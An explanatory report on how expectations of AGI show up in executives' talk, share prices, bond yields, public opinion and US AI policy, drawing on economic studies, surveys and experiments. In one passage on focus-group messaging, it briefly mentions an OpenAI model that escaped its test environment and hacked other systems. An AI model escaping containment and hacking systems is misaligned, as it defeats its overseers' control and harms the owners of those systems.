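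Most of what executives say about AI and productivity is about the future. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) draws on about 490,000 call transcripts from 5,198 companies between 2000 and 2025. A language model sorted roughly 911,000 sentences about productivity by whether they mentioned AI and whether they described the past, present or future. About 95 percent of the sentences that mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with about three-quarters of the others. That share was about the same in 2023 and 2025. A broad measure of US productivity grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

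This is good evidence that companies are buying AI in the hope of gains they haven't yet received, but weak evidence that they are betting on AGI. An executive may expect software to speed up claims processing next year without expecting a machine that can do everyone's job. Executives are also unlikely to tell shareholders that an expensive purchase will disappoint. The two Fed studies share an author, Aakash Kalyani, and draw on the same kind of transcripts, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

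### Measuring a reaction in share prices

AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) calls optimism about AI the main driver of the stock market's gains over the previous year. An event study can test part of such a claim. Researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract the predicted movement from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average daily gain when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly it responds to the market. Suppose a chip maker has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. On the day of an AI announcement, the market rises 1 percent and the chip maker's shares rise 4 percent. The model predicts a rise of 1.5 percent, so the abnormal return is 2.5 percent.

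That might still be chance. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points a day, a rise of 2.5 points is not unusual. Averaging over many announcements reduces this noise. With 29 unrelated events, the typical error in the average falls to 2 ÷ √29, or about 0.37 points, so an average rise of 2.5 points would be very hard to attribute to chance.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, applied this approach to releases of new AI models. They built an index of AI consumption from the weekly growth in AI use, spending and the number of users on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They then estimated how closely each American company's shares moved with the index over the previous 13 weeks, and compared the most exposed fifth of companies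 with the least exposed fifth.

Shares in the most exposed companies beat shares in the least exposed by 1.7 percent over five trading days around the 29 releases by leading laboratories. The gap shrank to 0.9 percent after adjustment for characteristics such as company size and recent performance. The evidence for this smaller gap is fairly weak, since one that large would occur by chance somewhat less than one time in 10. The response to 36 releases by other developers was smaller. When measured from five days before a leading laboratory's release, the unadjusted gap eventually reached about 3.5 percent, which suggests that some investors knew about the releases in advance or guessed they were coming.

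These results show that investors care about new models, but they provide little evidence on whether AGI expectations move share prices. An investor betting on AGI is unlikely to have chosen the companies whose shares rise when people use more AI. AppLovin, which helps app developers sell advertising, was the most exposed company in the S&P 500, while the chip maker AMD was among the most negatively exposed. The most exposed companies also kept outperforming in weeks without a major release, by 0.34 percent a week compared with 0.60 percent over the whole sample.

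To isolate the effect of talk, a researcher would need an announcement without a new product. An essay published by Citrini in February 2026 comes close. It is written as a memo from June 2028, looking back on a crisis in which companies had replaced office workers with AI and consumer spending had collapsed. The essay spread widely and the stock market fell. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, said the timing lined up but that the market had only "allegedly" responded. Halperin thought the scenario was economically inconsistent, because whoever receives the income from all that production has to spend it somewhere. If the essay did cause the fall, a story with no new facts about AI moved share prices. But it frightened investors about jobs and spending rather than extinction, and it lowered prices, which would count against the view that alarming stories about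 powerful AI make investors buy.

Short event windows can miss slow reactions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but the large fall in Nvidia's shares that people attributed to it came a week later. An event study that ended after five trading days would have missed the fall or caught only its beginning. Longer windows capture more of the reaction but also include more unrelated events.

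### Why a belief in AGI should raise interest rates

Beliefs about AGI are hard to infer from share prices because AGI could raise or lower them. Rapid growth would raise profits but might also raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. Extinction would make every share worthless. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates are a better guide, because expecting either rapid growth or extinction should raise them.

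Their argument begins with a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the consumption growth people expect. ρ measures impatience, or how much people prefer to have something now rather than later. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the benefit they get from one more dollar.

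Someone who expects to be much richer in 10 years has little reason to save now and may want to borrow against that future income. If most people expect this, savings become scarce and interest rates rise. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and growth at 1 percent, the formula gives a real interest rate of 2 percent. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI, in its benign form, as AI that raises growth above 30 percent a year. With growth at 30 percent, the real interest rate would be 31 percent.

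Fear of extinction raises ρ. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that everyone will die has another reason to spend now, since nobody may be left to use the savings. This adds about 5 percentage points to ρ, which raises the interest rate in the example from 2 to about 7 percent. Both optimists and pessimists about AGI should therefore want a high rate before they agree to save.

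When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post in early 2023, long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it. On March 31, 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal historical range, and he thought monetary policy had probably caused much of the rise. He didn't think investors were predicting explosive growth with strong confidence.

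The words "strong confidence" matter because a modest chance of AGI would barely affect interest rates. If investors see a 10 percent chance that money will be useless to them within 30 years, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about 10 percent less today. That discount raises the bond's annual return by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would raise it by about 2.3 points. Current rates are thus hard to reconcile with most investors expecting AGI to transform the world, but they are compatible with investors seeing a small chance of it, which could be enough to support a high share price.

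Even investors who feel sure AGI is coming may not expect growth of 30 percent, because a system could meet OpenAI's definition while regulation, construction and human habits held the economy back. Chow and colleagues show that uncertainty about growth also lowers the predicted interest rate, because people save more when they don't know what's coming. The formula then subtracts ½γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, the rate falls by 2 points (½ × 0.2² = 0.02).

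Investors could simply be wrong, too. Superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress, and nothing guarantees that bond traders did better.

### Bond yields around model releases

If a new model convinces investors that AGI is closer, the formula predicts that long-term interest rates will rise. In the latest version (July 2026) of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. (A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures.) On average, yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

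To check whether the yield movements could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates within the same years 5,000 times and measured how often yields moved as much around those dates. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after adjusting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of seeing movements that large by chance was about 4 percent. With 30 days on either side, it was about 13 percent, which most economists wouldn't count as reliable evidence.

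The releases also came close together. Their thirty windows of 31 trading days add up to 930 days, but the whole period had only about 760. Many days therefore fell into several windows, so the researchers had to use a regression to divide each day's movement among the releases.

They also used AGI forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13, and the fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking AGI timelines with prices, but yields moved in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts.

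Taken literally, the numbers are very hard to believe, because they would mean that three years of rapid AI progress had persuaded investors that AI would have much less effect than they had expected. Under the standard model, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total fall would be about 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

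Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron propose that growth makes the government a safer borrower. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, which leaves more money to repay bondholders. Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Their estimate of the resulting fall in yields is less reliable, because they give about 0.7 percentage points in one part of the article and 1.01 in another.

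The economist Caleb Maresca's models give opposite results for how transformative AI affects interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that expecting transformative AI could raise rates well before any breakthrough. In a later Maresca paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain how rates can fall. Good news about AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. If AGI can raise or lower interest rates depending on who gains from it, a low rate no longer shows that investors doubt AGI is coming.

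The fall in yields may not apply to all AI releases. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points after closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after open ones. The effect across all releases combined was roughly zero.

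It's odd that progress towards AGI should lower yields when a company keeps its model private and raise them when it doesn't, since the underlying technology is much the same. Investors might think that open models spread the gains more widely or lead more companies to borrow and invest. Björkegren acknowledges that release dates may coincide with other market movements. His study also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the AGI forecast earlier and those that moved it later. It covered a different set of models and ended earlier, so it doesn't refute Andrews and Farboodi, but their most interesting result needs testing on new releases.

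### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In September 2026, several people building AI asked for its development to slow down, and investors had to estimate what a slowdown would cost. In posts earlier that week, Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger had warned of human extinction.

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay that called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. In an interview Fortune published the same day, Sam Altman agreed that the industry should give society time to adapt. Elon Musk backed Amodei's proposal, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued against slowing down.

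By late morning on Monday, September 14, Nvidia had fallen more than 3 percent, while Intel, AMD and Marvell had fallen between 5 and 6 percent. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was down almost 6 percent. Alphabet had risen almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, but Amazon was down about 1.6 percent. Roytburg published these figures before noon, so they aren't closing prices.

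Luria attributed the split to who pays for data centres. Nvidia earns its money when other companies build them. If AI progress slowed, he told Roytburg, the cloud companies could "all stop building data centers" and profit from the ones they already had. Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. He compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with much more cash.

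This suggests that investors were reacting to a threat to spending rather than to a warning of danger. A slower race would give them a reason to sell Nvidia and buy Alphabet, while a greater fear of extinction would not. Coxon and Hubinger had also posted their warnings before the weekend, whereas the joint call for a slowdown was new. A closer test would compare how chip shares moved on the days of those two posts with how they moved on Monday.

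Some of Monday's 6 percent fall, however, may have had nothing to do with Amodei. Brent crude oil had climbed above $108 a barrel after Houthi attacks in the Middle East. The yield on 10-year US government bonds reached 5 percent, and traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. News like this can push down the share prices of fast-growing technology companies, and chip shares tend to swing more than most.

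Oil and interest rates don't so easily explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose, because bad economic news would normally hurt them too. Their rise makes Luria's explanation more convincing than it would be if every technology share had fallen. Amazon fits that explanation less well, since it too is one of the largest spenders on data centres. It also runs an enormous delivery business, which expensive oil hurts, and owns a large stake in Anthropic.

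Ives thought investors were worrying too much. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, he argued, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and Chinese companies weren't slowing at all. One of them, Z.AI, had raised another $5 billion that weekend. Luria doubted the slowdown was real, because no laboratory had announced it would stop training models. Anthropic had made $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months to August, Randall reports, and Amodei didn't cancel them in his essay.

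## How AGI and threat coverage changes what the public believes

Most people tell pollsters that AI worries them, but they rank it below problems such as war and unemployment, and they generally think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Experiments show that reading about extinction can change some beliefs about AI within minutes. It is much less clear whether years of such coverage have changed public opinion or drawn attention away from other concerns.

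### What people believe

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that 57 percent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Only 31 percent felt confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

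In several polls, around 60 percent of people also say they worry about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about jobs. But when Seismic asked people to compare AI with other problems, they ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can be sincere when they tell a pollster that runaway AI concerns them and still rarely think about it.

Asking the public about AGI is harder because people don't agree on what it is. Anthropic's survey avoided this problem by asking about specific tasks.

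### How the wording changes the answer

The results in the table depend heavily on the question asked. Two come from surveys by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) and one from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks. Kestin and Soares (2026) collected the others in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

| Question | People asked | Answer |
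|---|---|---|
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war? | 1,001 US voters, 2023 | 70% agreed |
| The same question | 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% agreed |
| Which three events could cause human extinction in the next century? | 350 US adults, 2023 | 12.3% mentioned AI |
| How risky is AI for society? | 2,519 US adults, 2025 | 48.6% said very or extremely |
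| How risky is AI for the average American? | The same 2,519 adults | 34.7% said very or extremely |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

In two surveys of Americans taken within a few months of each other, 70 percent of one sample agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 12 percent of the other named AI when asked what might cause extinction. People in the first survey only had to agree with a statement about AI, which even someone who saw a 1 percent chance of extinction could do, whereas people in the second had to think of AI themselves.

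The researchers' median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave high probabilities, which raised the mean to 16 percent. A journalist could accurately use either figure in a headline.

Kestin and Soares adapted the researchers' question for the audience at a book talk, and their changes probably raised the answers. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges, five of which started at 20 percent or higher. The middle option, which someone with no firm view might pick, was a 40 to 60 percent chance of catastrophe. The audience's median answer before the talk was in that range, although people who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of the public.

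### What extinction headlines do to readers

The distraction hypothesis is that focusing on existential risk takes attention or resources away from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it on individual readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were from the United Kingdom and the rest were from the United States.

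Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another read about AI's present dangers, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

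Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and severity, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they used all three measures.

The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, so some results would look convincing by chance. To account for this, they also calculated adjusted probabilities, which set a stricter test. The table compares people who read extinction headlines with the control group, and its last column shows which results passed the stricter test.

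| Belief | Experiment and scale | Difference | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause present harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Present harms are likely | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
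| Present harms would have a large impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The difference of 0.28 on a five-point scale is modest, about 7 percent of the scale's range, but it came from reading only five headlines. Even after reading them, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, though they rated the impact of the two about equally.

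Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. The June experiment didn't reproduce this. Its margin of error, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely. Only the May experiment had British participants, but Hoes and Gilardi don't attribute the difference in results to that.

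The experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate distraction effect, but the article's title is a little too definite. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems. The ratings also let participants give both extinction and job losses a higher score, but someone with one free evening a month for campaigning has to choose between them.

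### Longer warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much stronger material. Between January and May 2026, they gave some American participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. One passage compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. After excluding people who failed a reading test, they compared 97 participants' answers before and after reading the packet.

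After reading the packet, readers had a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues calculated that the answers were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they hadn't. Readers also had less faith in safety testing, with a ratio of about 37. The question about society was the same before and after the packet, but the questions about testing were different, so some of the change in faith in testing may come from the questions, and that result is less certain than the ratio suggests.

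Readers were no more likely to blame developers for harm, and their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. More surprisingly, the results were inconclusive on whether people became more worried about losing control of AI, one of the main fears behind such warnings.

At the book talk, held at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented his warning for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, his co-author on the paper, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 33 percent gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards, 7 percent gave a lower one and 61 percent didn't change their answer. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten self-described experts, none became more worried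 and two became less worried.

This pattern suggests that warnings most affect people who haven't heard the arguments before, but the groups are very small and the attendees chose to come. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed seven groups of 50 Americans before and after they read or watched one real news item each. People's average estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and their concern about AI rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The largest rise in the extinction estimate followed an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down.

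The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets had more influence. After an Economist item, 52 percent of participants ranked AI higher as a possible cause of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. The figure was around 30 percent after items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. But with 50 people per group, each percentage has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. The items also differed in speakers, length and arguments, so trust may not have caused the gap.

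More seriously, the Observatory had no control group. Participants who answer the same question about extinction before and after watching a video about AI causing extinction can easily guess what the researcher is interested in. Some may mention AI the second time because the video reminded them of it, even though they are no more worried than before.

Positive messages about AI also change opinions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's environmental effects. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. In an older American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues), people who read descriptions of AI as social progress supported it more than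 those who read descriptions of it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves.

### Extinction compared with nearer dangers

A message can make people believe in a danger without making them do anything about it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important.

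Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked in the bottom two themes for most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues aren't neutral, because they accept that AI could cause human extinction and want public anger about nearer dangers to produce laws that would also reduce that risk. They therefore had a reason to look for effective messages, but no obvious reason to make extinction look like an ineffective one. The small number of messages is a bigger weakness. One unusual message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and three badly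 worded sentences could have done the same to the extinction theme.

The method also produces only relative scores, so extinction could come last whether all 18 messages made people more willing to act or none did. The test did not record whether anyone signed a petition afterwards. There is reason for caution even about the winning theme, because participants in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

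Campaigners may be able to warn about present and future dangers together. The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, recording their reactions to messages about AI. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most persuasive story began with present concerns such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how most voters would react, but the result fits Seismic's finding that people respond to dangers they can picture.

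### Distraction in newsrooms and legislatures

Many critics who make the distraction argument are talking about institutions. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

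Experiments on readers can't settle whether extinction warnings draw institutions' attention away from bias, because readers can worry about both problems while institutions have limited time. A senator may think bias and extinction are equally serious but have time for only one AI hearing that month. If that hearing is about extinction, bias doesn't get one, even though nobody has become less worried about it. Similarly, a newspaper with one AI reporter can't cover an extinction warning and a biased hiring system on the same afternoon.

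But total attention can also grow. News coverage of AI grew several times over after ChatGPT's release, and few AI articles mentioned existential risk. Extinction stories may have displaced some others, but they can't have taken up much space.

Foundations continued to fund work on AI's present harms after the warnings of spring 2023. In August that year the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three years. In November ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on such work. Foundations take months to approve grants, though, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given without them.

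Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright were higher after that spring than before it, while searches for autonomous weapons fell. Several prominent critics of extinction warnings, including Emily Bender, also gained Twitter followers unusually fast. The debate about extinction may have given critics of the warnings a larger audience, but growing interest in AI as a whole could also explain most of these increases.

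The evidence is mixed on whether governments focus on existential danger at the expense of present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain the next month, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential danger, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms. That is reasonable if those processes get as much attention from ministers as a summit does.

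*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into separate claims, including that talk of existential risk makes politicians focus on the future and that this draws attention away from present harms. It finds the argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to present harms has in some cases grown. But that attention might have grown faster without the warnings, so its growth doesn't rule out distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A better test would count the hours that legislators and reporters spend on existential risk and on present harms before and after a major warning.

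### What people who work in AI take from the debate

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examines how people make sense of AI. It draws on about 371,000 newspaper articles, 1.4 million tweets, and 57 interviews from 2021 and 2023 with 44 AI professionals, 13 of whom took part twice. The interviewees included managers, data scientists and software engineers, so they knew far more about AI than most newspaper readers.

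Even so, many interviewees struggled to keep up. One policy specialist said in 2023 that he had difficulty "thinking beyond the weekend". Those who discussed the moral questions of whether to slow AI down or speed it up tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. Some dismissed the subject, including one who said he would "switch off completely" when he heard "catastrophic" or any similarly big word. Interviewees consistently thought that someone else should make the difficult trade-offs.

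Anthis and colleagues suggest that people remember a simplified version of a complicated warning. If a campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict regulation, an investor may remember only that it is coming, and put money into building it. The researchers' main example is a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, said that Yudkowsky, one of AI's best-known critics, had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have meant this partly as a jibe, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods can't show what effect such messages have.

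### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and the Observatory all measured opinions soon after people had read or watched something, so none of these experiments shows whether a warning still affects people a month later. Small effects could add up over years of headlines, or each could fade within a day.

Repeated surveys give only hints about whether coverage has a lasting effect. The Observatory found that 6.9 percent of respondents in December 2022 and 12.3 percent in April 2023 named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any news items. (It calls this growth of 178 percent, but the correct figure is about 78 percent.) ChatGPT had just become famous and the pause letter had just come out, so either could explain the rise. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed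 the same Americans more than once and found that reading technology news predicted later changes in their support for AI. That makes a lasting effect more plausible, but people who read technology news differ from others in many ways that could also explain the changes.

Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence that fear of extinction was growing, despite three years of prominent warnings. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot. Searches are a poor measure of belief, and these data end before the mathematical breakthroughs and calls for a slowdown in 2026.

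### Action, resignation and distrust

There is little evidence that warnings of extinction make people politically active. Such warnings could instead make people give up if the danger seems too large to prevent. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, but they concede nobody has tested this explanation directly for AI. Many of their respondents already saw technological change as something that happens to them.

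The FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate social issues, advises against stories that present harm as inevitable. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), it recommends explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. The institute based its advice on interviews, group discussions and a survey of 8,255 US adults. It designed this research to find ways to win support for fairer technology, not to test whether extinction warnings make people feel resigned.

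Many people also distrust AI companies. In Seismic's five-country survey, 42 percent thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. Warnings may not be the cause, since many respondents were already critical of social media companies and their leaders. In Hou and colleagues' study, people who read the Doomsday material lost some faith in safety testing but didn't hold developers any more responsible for harm.

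These results are mixed for a company that hopes to benefit from warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's readers came to see AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, which is the impression of power that critics say the companies want to create. But Hou and colleagues' readers also thought worse of AI's effect on society, and people who feel that way may want to restrict it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) draws on US survey data in which people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support slowing it down and banning some uses, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support a slowdown. These correlations don't show that a frightening article would change anyone's position on a ban, but they suggest that a company whose warnings alarm the public will find it easier to avoid restrictions if the public also trusts it.

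## How AGI framings influence laws, public spending and safety funding

Legislators who believe that AGI is coming soon can favor opposite policies, depending on which danger worries them. Those who think AGI endangers everyone may want governments to test it, slow it down or forbid it, while those who fear that China will build it first may want governments to help pay for it and remove rules that delay it. AI companies use both arguments, sometimes in the same document. When Anthropic (2026) announced its second $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, it asked for government powers to block dangerous models. It also asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips to protect an American lead it called "tenuous".

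Many AI laws came after famous warnings, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warnings caused them. The evidence is better if an official quotes a warning when announcing a policy, or if a law contains a provision that would make little sense without the warning.

### The fear of Japan in the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might dominate computing and urged a national response.

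American computer companies had already formed a joint research consortium. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain began its own £350 million programme. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust damages that companies could owe for doing research together. Supporters pointed out that Japanese companies already cooperated this way.

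Japan spent about $400 million and ended its project in 1992 without the commercial success it had hoped for. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion over ten years, though a new head of its computing office cut AI funding sharply from 1987. In their 2002 history of the initiative, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude that it produced significant technical successes but never machine intelligence. Their assessment is more favorable than the AI Now Institute's. Neither country could build the technology it feared the other would develop.

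The antitrust law is the best evidence that fear of Japan changed policy, because its supporters cited Japanese competition as a reason for it. The evidence is weaker for DARPA's billion dollars. DARPA's computer scientists had their own reasons to want a large programme, and a self-driving military vehicle was an odd response to a civilian project in an allied country. Fear of Japan probably helped DARPA get money from Congress for work it already wanted to do.

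### The race with China

On November 19, 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China published 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as AI that equals or exceeds people in every cognitive domain. The commission didn't specify how to invest the money, and critics found little evidence in its report that China had such a program. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military.

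Congress didn't create the programme the commission proposed. A year later President Trump made the same comparison when he launched the Genesis Mission, calling it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the mission's purpose was to speed up science with government data and supercomputers, and his order didn't provide a new budget.

Stargate, the $500 billion computing project, had more to do with AGI but used private money. When OpenAI and its partners announced it at the White House in January 2025, they said it would secure American leadership in AI. Trump described China as a competitor and promised to use emergency powers to help the project get electricity. This political support and help with construction may have been worth more to OpenAI than a modest grant.

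Two months later OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state AI laws. It also asked for the right to train on copyrighted material, and warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers had that data and American ones didn't.

That July, the administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, in which it promised faster permits for data centres and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. These measures resemble what OpenAI had asked for, but the company was one of about 10,000 people and organisations that sent comments. Trump had also revoked President Biden's AI safety order on his first day in office, before OpenAI sent its comments.

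An executive order from December 2025 is stronger evidence. Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies therefore had to be free of cumbersome regulation. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the race as his reason for the policy, although he may have wanted it anyway. The same argument had failed in Congress five months earlier, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

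Talk of a race has brought AI laboratories relatively little public money. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Their combined maximum of $800 million is less than DARPA spent on Strategic Computing, even without adjusting for inflation, and Amazon spent more than 40 times that maximum on capital projects in a single quarter of 2025. The US government had to fund the race itself in the 1980s but can now leave most of the funding to investors.

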